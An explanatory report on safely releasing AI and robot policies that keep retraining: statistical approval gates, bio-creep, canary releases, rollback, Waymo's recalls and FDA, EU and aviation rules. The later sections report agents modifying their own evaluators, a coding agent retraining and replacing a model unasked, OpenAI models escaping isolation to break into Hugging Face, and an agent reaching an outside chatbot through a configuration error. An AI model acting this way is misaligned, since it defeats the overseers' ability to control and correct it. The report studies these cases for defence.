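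In experiments with a simulated car, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that estimates based on these weights could not justify switching to policies too different from the old one. Combining the weights with predictions from a learned model allowed larger improvements.

As with Robin's log, a developer can learn little from records about actions the old policy rarely or never took. This kind of test works only if the old policy sometimes varied its choices and the developer logged how likely each choice was.

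The formula assumes that the average of the weighted scores is roughly normally distributed, which may not be true when a few weights are very large. Thomas and colleagues also gave a more cautious bound that caps large values and doesn't need this assumption. In the simulated car task, one version of their method needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement, and another needed 400. Across their tests, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed should have failed, below the permitted 5%.

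However, that 5% risk applies to each test separately. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a mistake in the original paper about repeated updates. If each test has a risk $\delta$ of passing a bad policy, the chance that at least one passes in $k$ updates can be as high as $k\delta$, not $2\delta$. At 5% per test, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

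### How much can a clean test prove?

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If a candidate fails a share $p$ of its tasks, the chance that it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p_{\text{max}} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 120 clean trials, the true rate could therefore still be 2.5%. For the 96-robot fleet, that would mean about 246 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials, or about three days of work for the whole fleet.

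The trials must also resemble the real work. If one unusual type of package makes up one in 1,000 of a warehouse's deliveries, 120 random trials have an 89% chance of including none. A regression suite should therefore deliberately include rare cases, even though its results then can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

A gate that is good enough for weekly releases may not be good enough for releases every few hours. At Cursor's fastest pace, one version every five hours, a company would release about 1,750 versions a year. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2% of candidates are harmful and the gate misses a tenth of those. Of about 35 harmful candidates a year, three or four would get through. With weekly releases and the same rates, one would get through about every ten years. To let through only one a year at the faster pace, the gate would have to catch about 97% of harmful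 candidates.

A much stricter test can require only a few times as many trials. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing any candidate in a year. It could divide the 5% among all 1,750 releases, allowing each test a risk of about one in 35,000. For clean trials, the 3 in the formula would become about 10.5, so each candidate would need three and a half times as many trials. That is practical in a simulator, but much less so on real robots. Some harmful versions will therefore still get through, and developers need ways to limit the damage, such as giving each new version to a few machines first.

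### Small losses that add up

If a company updates often, small losses can accumulate, even if each update is unlikely to do much harm. No test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, so many gates accept a candidate if it is no more than a small margin worse than the current version. If the margin is one point and each update lowers the success rate by that much, twelve updates can reduce it from 90% to 78%, although each one passes. Researchers who study drug trials call this "bio-creep".

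If the developer instead compares every candidate with the original version, the twelfth update must still succeed at least 89% of the time, apart from errors in the test. The original version has to attempt the same current tasks as the candidate, because a score from June may not be comparable with one from December.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates bio-creep in software that diagnoses patients. Each proposed update slightly improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) and worsened the other by twice as much. The gate allowed a loss of up to five points on either measure.

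| What each update had to match | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% |

In a simulation, comparing each new version with the last approved one led to a loss of about seven points on each measure, while comparing it with the original limited the loss to about one. The simulation was designed to produce bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive approved updates, so it shows how much loss an approval test can allow rather than how much usually occurs.

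A fixed baseline can also be too easy to beat. In a second simulation, the software started at about 70% on both measures. The proposed updates got better for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The gate that compared updates with the original version approved 42 of them, because even a poor update could beat such a weak baseline, and the software ended at about 75%. It ended at about 80% with the gate that used the last approved version and with the gate that used every approved version.

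Comparing each candidate with every version approved so far protects the starting performance and later gains, but it slows improvement. When every proposal was a real improvement, this gate approved three updates, while the fixed-baseline gate approved 16. The final versions were almost equally good, but patients would have waited longer for the improvements. Feng and colleagues suggest that automatic gates might handle frequent small updates, with human experts doing a thorough review every couple of years.

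### One category can fall while the average rises

An agent's average score can rise while one important ability gets worse. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a language model that repeatedly rewrote its own prompt. When the gate checked only the average, the agent lost one category of task at some point in 13 of 30 runs, although its average score rose. Testing only the final version would not have revealed any of these losses. The agent lost no category in 30 runs with a gate that also compared every category with its starting level, or in 30 runs with a gate that used each category's best level so far instead.

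Hamm and Zhang proved a limit on the loss when a gate uses the starting level. If $s_c(h_t)$ is the true success rate of version $t$ on category $c$, then with high probability

$$s_c(h_t) \;\ge\; s_c(h_0) - \eta - 2\bar{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $h_0$ is the original version, $\eta$ is the loss the developer allows, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the largest error expected in any measured success rate. The limit stays the same no matter how many updates the gate accepts, but if the gate compares each candidate only with its predecessor, the total loss can grow by $\eta$ with every update.

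The guarantee can be weak because $\bar{\varepsilon}$ can be large. With ten categories, 1,000 fresh tasks in each and a 5% risk of error per decision, the formula gives an error of up to 5.8 points. A developer who allows a loss of one point is guaranteed only that no category will lose more than 12.6 points. Reducing the error to half a point would take more than 130,000 tasks per category. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, which helps explain why the rule worked well in the experiments with far fewer tasks.

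The guarantees of such gates also depend on stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier protections against bio-creep hold only if the data distribution stays the same. An agent can break this condition itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that deploying an edit changes the distribution on which the edit is judged.

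### Why a test set wears out

The more candidates developers try on the same test set, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck, but they want to reuse the set because assembling a new one takes work. Suppose 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the current version, and the developer tests each on the same 1,000 tasks with a standard error of 1.65 points. The highest-scoring candidate will typically appear about four points better than the current version.

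The problem gets worse if the developer, or the software that proposes updates, can see the detailed results. The next candidate can then improve on the tested tasks without improving on others. Hamm and Zhang cite a prompt-rewriting system whose reported scores were 5 to 20 points higher on the tasks it had used than on new ones.

The most reliable solution is to use fresh tasks for every decision. A deployed fleet encounters new tasks every day, so the main expense is getting trustworthy labels. If fresh tasks are too expensive, the developer can hide the test set and reveal only whether each candidate passed. Hamm and Zhang proved that this allows limited reuse, provided the set is large enough and the developer replaces it after a certain number of approvals. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a hidden set used for many proposals still needs a statistical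 justification.

A developer can also round the results so they reveal less, and raise the pass mark to allow for the number of attempts. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, extended this approach to account for the similarity between successive versions. Nearly identical candidates tend to pass or fail together, so testing a second one adds little chance of a lucky pass and the correction can be smaller. Their method controlled the rate of bad approvals and accepted substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

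### A household agent that tests its own edits

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) gives an unusually detailed example of a gate. The agent used a 27-billion-parameter language model and worked in ALFWorld, a household simulation in which it read descriptions of rooms and typed commands. Its tasks included cleaning a knife and looking at an alarm clock under a lamp. During breaks from work, which the researchers call nights, the agent studied its own records and rewrote some of its weights directly, without training.

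The agent often wasted a step by reasoning until its reply reached the length limit, before it gave a command. On the night of its successful edit, it found that 1,366 of 4,418 recorded steps had ended this way. It compared the internal activity behind short and overlong replies and used the difference to change one of the network's 1,184 weight arrays.

The agent ran 13 paired tests that night, with the edited and unedited versions attempting the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. Its first edits had no clear effect, and another appeared to make replies longer. The agent reversed that edit, strengthened it and eventually got five clearly favourable results. It then requested a final comparison on 256 tasks that it hadn't been allowed to use during the night. It was supposed to keep the edit if wasted steps fell by more than two standard errors and completed tasks did not fall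 by more than two standard errors.

Wasted steps fell by 6.3 points, and the agent kept the edit, the only one it kept in four nights. On the fourth night, another edit looked promising on the practice tasks but brought no gain on the reserved ones, so the agent withdrew it.

The researchers then ran thousands of episodes on tasks that the agent had never used at night. The completion rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). But 11.9% of paired episodes changed from completed to failed, while 15.5% changed from failed to completed. For a household robot, it would matter which tasks the new failures were in.

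The gate could also let small losses add up, though four nights were too few to reveal this. It compared each edit with the previous night's version, not with the original. In the final comparison, the standard error for completed tasks was 2.1 points, so a measured drop of four points would not have counted as clear. In the worst case, twelve edits could each lose four points and still pass, for a total loss of 48 points. That is unlikely if the edits also reduce wasted steps.

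More importantly, every measure concerned performance, such as completed tasks, wasted steps and the length of replies. The gate didn't test whether the agent still refused harmful instructions or avoided damaging objects. This matters because the edit made the agent less likely to recheck its reasoning, and the share of replies without words such as "wait" or "however" rose from 42% to 48%. In ALFWorld this mostly saved time, but on a real robot some of the skipped checks might have prevented an accident. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that an update's local success is evidence that it is useful but doesn't justify using it more widely.

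A new version of the agent controlling a physical robot would also need to pass separate safety tests for contact force, distance from people and the handling of fragile objects, each with its own limits. If it fails any of these tests, it should not replace the old version, even if it completes more tasks.

### How Waymo releases a retrained driver

Waymo also checks safety before it replaces its driving software, and people take part in the decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company uses its cars' experience to improve this software, which it calls the Driver. A second program, the Critic, searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those situations and adds them to the training data. It tests the retrained Driver in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the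 new version only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The review covers more than the problem that prompted the retraining. *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve readiness criteria that Waymo applies before major changes, including software updates that affect safety. The criteria cover whether the driving system meets its stated requirements, performs well where it will operate, and has known risks under control, and whether monitoring is in place to detect new risks. A steering committee and a safety board have defined roles in the decision, which combines measurements with expert judgment.

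This process takes more work than the household agent's single comparison, but a mistake by a car can kill someone. Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is evidence that the whole system is safe, but it can't show how much the release process contributed compared with the sensors, the maps or the Driver itself.

The Critic is meant to stop the Driver from "grading its own homework", as Waymo puts it. However, Waymo builds the Driver, the Critic and the simulator from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts for each job. An improvement in one can therefore benefit the others, but they may also share weaknesses. If the foundation model doesn't recognise an unusual kind of roadworks barrier, the Driver might hit it, the Critic might not flag the error, and the simulator might never produce such a barrier.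 Crash reports, riders' complaints and the judgment of human experts are valuable partly because they don't depend on that model.

### Why the proposer should not be the only judge

Software that the household agent couldn't change chose the reserved tasks, kept them hidden, ran the comparisons and marked small differences as noise, so the agent was just partly "its own examiner". The agent controlled only the decision at the end. It followed the evidence both times it requested a final comparison, but two decisions are too few to show that it always would. With almost no extra work, the same software could have applied the rule automatically, which would have removed the risk of the agent ignoring the evidence.

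An agent that judges its own proposals can have the same problem as one that labels its own data. If it wrongly counts a torn bag as a successful pick, it will train the next version to tear bags and then score that version highly. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that this can become a self-confirming loop when the agent uses overlapping evidence to produce an update and to judge it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends a separate evaluator that checks the state of the world instead of the agent's account of its work, which is much the same remedy as for labels.

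An agent with enough access could also change the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when agents modify their evaluators, reported gains may come from the new tests rather than better behaviour. A developer who needs to revise a test can run the old and new versions on the same frozen candidates, then compare the results with a separate measure of success. If the new test approves candidates that do worse on that measure, the revision has weakened the test.

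A developer also can't assume that an agent will wait for permission to update itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a September 2026 experiment in which a coding agent was asked to fix an application that ran on the same model as the agent. The agent retrained and replaced that model, although nobody had told it to.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adapts an engineering standard to explain what makes a verifier independent. The verifier should not share the proposer's reasoning or working files, and should ideally use a different model. The proposer should not be able to start, configure or stop the verification, and the verifier should have no stake in approving the result. A human reviewer may have such a stake if their bonus depends on releasing updates quickly. Reviewers can also give too much weight to user approval, as OpenAI's did with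 GPT-4o.

Independent checks take time and can reject useful updates. An agent may also diagnose its own failures better than an outsider, as the household agent did when it traced wasted steps to overlong replies. It makes sense to let an agent investigate problems, propose changes and run preliminary tests, as long as something else controls the final test and the release.

There is less agreement on whether a person must approve each update. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* argues that separating these jobs doesn't require human approval for every low-impact update. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform for improving deployed agents that requires a person to approve every change to their weights, because the AI judges that assess such changes can fail without warning. The stricter rule is easier to justify for a robot working beside people than for an agent that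 suggests code edits. If software can check the outcome directly and a mistake is easy to reverse, independent automatic approval may be enough.

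## How can a bad version be caught and undone after release?

A bad version is easier to undo if few machines are running it when someone notices the problem, so developers often release in stages. In shadow mode, the new version receives live inputs and its choices are logged, but the old version still controls the machine. A canary release then gives the new version control of a few machines, and the rest of the fleet gets it only if those machines do well.

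### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode tests a candidate on real inputs, including kinds that no test suite contains. Software can count how often the candidate crashes, responds too late or proposes a movement the arm can't make. It can also pick out the cases where the candidate's output differs from the deployed version's, for engineers to review first. Before the imaginary warehouse arm's new version handled any bags, a day in shadow mode would have shown engineers that it proposed pressing soft ones against the conveyor wall.

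Shadow mode would not have shown whether the bags would tear. Suppose the two versions choose the same pick for 92% of packages, and 95% of those picks succeed. Those shared successes cover 87.4% of all packages. For the other 8%, the log contains only the results of the old version's picks, so the candidate's success rate could be anywhere from 87.4%, if all its other picks fail, to 95.4%, if they all succeed. If the old version succeeds 94% of the time, shadow mode can't settle which version is better, however long it runs.

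Tasks with many steps are even harder to test this way, because shadow mode has the same weakness as replayed recordings. Once the two versions disagree, the inputs reflect only what the old version did. For example, the log can record that a candidate would have braked later at a crossing, but not whether the pedestrian would have jumped back.

### How long does a canary release need?

A canary release shows what happens when the candidate acts. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 works 20 hours a day, and the old version has one fault per 100 robot-hours that needs human help. Engineers install the candidate on five robots, which together work 100 hours a day. These robots should have about one fault a day if the candidate is no worse, and two if its fault rate has doubled. Two faults in one day would be weak evidence that the candidate is worse, because five robots with the old rate would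 have two or more faults on 26% of days.

After ten days, or 1,000 robot-hours, the old rate would have produced ten faults on average and the doubled rate 20. If faults are independent and $m$ is the expected number, the chance of exactly $n$ faults is

$$P(N=n) = \frac{e^{-m}m^n}{n!}.$$

Engineers could stop the release if a 16th fault occurs within the 1,000 hours. By this formula, they would stop a candidate with the old fault rate 4.9% of the time and one with twice that rate 84% of the time. They would need many more hours to apply the same kind of rule to rarer faults.

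| Old fault rate | Robot-hours needed | With five robots | With all 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 1,000 | 10 days | Half a day |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 10,000 | 100 days | 5 days |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 100,000 | 2.7 years | 50 days |

Much larger increases show up sooner. A second rule could stop the release after five faults in the first 100 hours. It would catch a tenfold increase on the first day 97% of the time, and would stop a candidate with the old fault rate only 0.4% of the time. A small canary is therefore good at detecting large increases in common faults, but it is poor at finding rare, serious ones, so engineers have to rely on warning signs that occur more often, such as hard braking or excessive grip force.

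The first rule allows 16 faults whether five robots or 100 produce them. But reports of faults often arrive late, and five robots cause fewer faults during the delay. If customers take three days to report torn bags, five robots with the doubled rate will cause about six more faults before the company hears of the 16th, while 100 robots will cause about 120.

A fleet that retrains every night can't keep each candidate on five robots for ten days. To collect 1,000 robot-hours in one day, it would have to install the candidate on half the fleet, which defeats the purpose of a canary. It could instead train every night but release only one candidate every ten days. Popular software can collect data faster. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a candidate given 1% of them would receive about 2,800 every minute.

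The canary machines also have to do typical work, alongside machines running the old version for comparison. Some problems appear only at full scale. If five driverless taxis take a side street to avoid a busy road, nobody will notice, but 500 could block the side street.

### Staged release at OpenAI

AI laboratories also release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers the safeguards as well as the model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the stages in detail.

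During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Before staff use a model in their everyday work, the company tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions. It also replays records of Codex coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews alerts from the period of staff use.

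Releasing a model to staff first works much like a canary release, but is riskier. A warehouse can first try a new version where mistakes do little harm. OpenAI's staff use models with access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which the company regards as a major increase in risk. It monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, especially for attempts to send confidential data elsewhere.

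A model can also do harm before it reaches the staff. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. In response, OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal that OpenAI has yet to reach.

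### Limits that don't learn

At every stage of a release, some machines may be running a faulty version. A separate checker between the policy and the motors can limit the harm those machines do. It examines each movement the policy proposes, then allows it, reduces its speed or force, or hands control to a simple backup controller that stops the arm. Neither the checker nor the backup controller learns, so retraining the policy can't weaken them, and engineers don't have to repeat every test of them after each update.

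A speed limit near people shows how this works. Let $v$ be the arm's speed, $t$ the delay before it starts to brake, $a$ its rate of braking, $w$ a person's walking speed and $d$ the distance between them. The arm can stop before the two meet if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right) \le d.$$

The first two terms give the distance the arm travels before it stops, and the third gives the distance the person walks in that time. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the arm may move at up to about 1.5 metres per second when the person is one metre away. At half a metre, the limit is about 0.7 metres per second. If a retrained policy proposes 3 metres per second, the checker reduces the speed regardless of why the policy proposed it.

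For a coding agent, the checker could be a fixed list of permitted commands, or a rule that a person must confirm every deletion. Such a rule would still apply if the agent had stopped asking for confirmation on its own after retraining.

Many failures stay within the limits, though. A force that is safe for a box of books can crush a carton of glassware, and a limit low enough for glass may stop the arm from lifting the books. A coding agent might use one permitted command to read a customer list and another to post it on a public page. A checker also depends on its sensors, so a faulty camera could make a person seem farther away than they are. Stopping can also be unsafe, as when a car halts in a freeway lane.

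There is good reason to keep the limits outside the policy rather than trust the agent to notice and correct its own mistakes. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots that plan and act for themselves, cautions that current systems offer no general guarantee of safe behaviour over long tasks or of recovery from unexpected failures.

The checker also affects the training data. Suppose the policy proposes moving at 3 metres per second, the checker reduces this to 0.7, and the pick succeeds. The log has to record 0.7 as the action. If it records 3, training will count the fast movement as a success and make it more common. Engineers should also track how often the checker intervenes. A jump after an update suggests that the new policy is more dangerous, even if the checker has so far prevented any harm.

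### Restoring the old version and cleaning the data

To roll back a release, the company has to have kept the old weights along with the software, settings and stored memory that went with them, because the old weights may not work with a new camera or control program. It should also decide in advance when to stop, such as at the 16th fault in a canary release or after any injury. Otherwise people will have to agree on a threshold while the faulty version is still in use, and they may be tempted to explain away the early signs, much as OpenAI discounted its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

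Stopping a model can be much faster than deciding to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. An automatic rule saves time but interrupts some harmless work.

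Restoring the old weights isn't enough if the agent retrains automatically. Suppose version 12 of the warehouse arm's policy starts work on Monday and presses bags against the wall. Monday's records help train version 13, and Tuesday's help train version 14. On Wednesday, engineers discover torn bags. They have to go back to version 11, because version 13 learned from version 12's picks and is no safer. They also have to pause retraining and set aside everything that versions 12, 13 and 14 recorded. Otherwise, if the perception system labelled those picks as successes, the next retraining could teach the same grip again.

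The engineers also need to examine the data that produced version 12. If a wrong label in Sunday's records made the grip look good, retraining version 11 on those records could recreate the fault even after the engineers remove every later record. They should quarantine the bad version's records rather than delete them, because pictures of torn bags with corrected labels are useful examples of failure. These steps depend on a log of which version produced each record. They are harder in fleets like SOP's, whose weights change too often for a clear boundary between good and bad versions. The developer of such a fleet can save a copy of the weights every hour and return to the last copy saved before the trouble began.

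The older version may have its own faults, or may no longer suit a warehouse whose packages have changed. A rollback also can't undo harm the agent has already done, such as a torn bag, a deleted file that had no backup or an injured worker.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

When machines share a policy, they can all make the same mistake. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones.

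Waymo responded to the problem by restricting freeway driving after a meeting on May 19. It began installing new software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25. By June 29, every car able to drive without a human had the update. The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems capable of driverless freeway travel. The report doesn't trace the fault to a particular release, so Waymo may not have had an earlier version without the fault to restore. Restricting the cars protected people before engineers had a fix, although it disrupted freeway service for more than five weeks. Waymo had taken a similar approach earlier in the year in another recall, for which NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and updated maps as a temporary remedy.

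In the autumn, Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway rides nationwide.

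Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed. Waymo was still working on a software fix, and the temporary remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6. According to Rivers, each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

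Neither the June recall report nor the news coverage of the November recalls links any of these incidents to retraining. Waymo left the June report's field for the cause of the defect blank. The autumn incidents could mean that the June update had missed some kinds of closure, or that a later update had undone part of it. The case is therefore evidence of how a company contains a fault that its machines share, but not evidence that retraining caused the fault.

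It also shows how little a small canary release can reveal about rare mistakes. The 4,488 vehicles had eight incidents in 37 days, or one every four or five days. If the incidents had been spread evenly, a canary of 45 cars, or 1% of the fleet, would have had one about every 460 days. But they came in clusters, so a canary might have had several in one night or none for years.

A corrected version can also fail. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected cars had already received updated software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo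 said the fix was in place.

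## What do safety rules require of products that keep learning?

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually deals with faulty driving software only after it has reached the road, as it did with Waymo's. Medical devices, aircraft and many other products need an assessment before they go on sale. That assessment covers the tested version, which is a problem if the product later retrains on its own data.

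Five sets of rules take three approaches to products that keep learning. US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act let a manufacturer settle some changes in advance. European guidance for aircraft covers only models that stop learning before approval. The UN's rules for road vehicles and the US military's rules for autonomous weapons require checks on changes as they happen.

### A plan for future changes to a medical device

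A US manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

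The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the August 2025 reissue keeps them. The recommendations aren't binding, but the law requires the FDA to authorize a plan before anyone can use it.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.

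The description of modifications states the planned change and its limits. In this example, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the pass marks in advance. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The impact assessment weighs benefits against risks. For example, nurses would hear fewer needless alarms, but a less sensitive model might miss a patient in danger.

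The FDA leaves the example's figures blank. Suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes, the margin is two points, and the old and new versions disagree on 6% of episodes, half in each direction. Suppose also that the test allows a 5% risk of passing a version that is two points worse. By the formula for paired trials, a new version exactly as sensitive as the original would need about 930 test episodes for an 80% chance of passing. If the test hospitals recorded 30 episodes a day, collecting a fresh test set would take a month.

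The margin is measured from the original device, not the latest version, to guard against bio-creep, where small losses in performance add up over successive updates. The manufacturer must also document each change, and should update the labelling and tell users.

Even an improvement can require a new application. In a second version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the FDA would have to review the change. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the improvement, but the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it would also need a new application.

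If a company releases a significant change outside its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too, which keeps a manufacturer from lowering the pass mark after a failed test.

The recommendations also cover updates that software makes automatically, including continuous learning, but the FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for them. The manufacturer should say which changes are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with FDA staff before applying. In all six of the FDA's worked examples, however, the manufacturer makes and tests the change, so a company that wants its device to retrain without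 human involvement can apply but has no example to follow.

### Planned learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its safety duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products that already need an outside assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

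Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance are exempt, but the technical documentation must describe them and the measures that will keep the system compliant.

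Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains every month on employers' decisions. The company's documentation could describe the monthly retraining and set a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. A new version within those limits would need no new assessment. If accuracy for one group fell below the minimum and the software no longer met the Act's requirements, the exception wouldn't apply. The exception also wouldn't cover using the software to decide whom to dismiss if the company had assessed it only for hiring.

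The same software could easily create a feedback loop. If it ranks older applicants too low, employers will interview fewer of them, and the next version will learn that employers seldom want older applicants. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any loops that remain. It doesn't specify how to do this or how much bias may remain. A provider might ask employers to interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants, much as an audit of passed parts exposed the inspection robot's missed defects, but the Article doesn't set the size of the sample.

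The Act's advance approval can also be weaker than the FDA's. For hiring software and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no authority has to agree beforehand that the planned changes are safe, though authorities can investigate later. The Act therefore depends heavily on monitoring after sale. Recital 155, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, calls this monitoring key to handling risks from systems that keep learning.

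Responsibility can also move to the customer. An employer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the hiring software by retraining it on its own staff records. Many customers would have neither the original training data nor the skills to repeat the assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their designs change significantly. The provider of an older system that retrains every month may therefore have to determine when retraining has changed its design significantly.

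### Aircraft models that stop learning before approval

*Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. The designer directly controls a learned model, which has finished learning, while a learning model keeps adapting in the environment where it operates. The FAA wants separate methods for showing that each is safe.

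Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA considers a learned model the easier case because engineers can establish its safety during design and validation. A learning model might adapt in ways that worsen its performance and weaken the safety its designers originally showed, according to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, largely agrees. It expects current certification to suit most learned AI but thinks learning AI will need new regulatory approaches.

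The March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that are frozen by the time of approval, so it excludes learning in operation. It also excludes reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a system has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

In aviation, even frozen models face limits. Engineers give each part of a system an assurance level according to how serious its failure would be. For aircraft, EASA said it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only in parts below the two highest levels. It set a stricter limit for models trained on unlabelled data, because methods for showing that they work on new data are less mature.

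In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow aircraft to learn in flight, since a developer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

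The FAA's roadmap and EASA's concept paper describe how the agencies intend to judge applications, and neither is a law that forbids learning in flight. But an applicant can't get approval without an accepted way to show that a system is safe, and so far the agencies have concentrated on frozen models. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists model updates among the things that can disrupt an AI system's performance, and includes configuration control in the evidence it expects.

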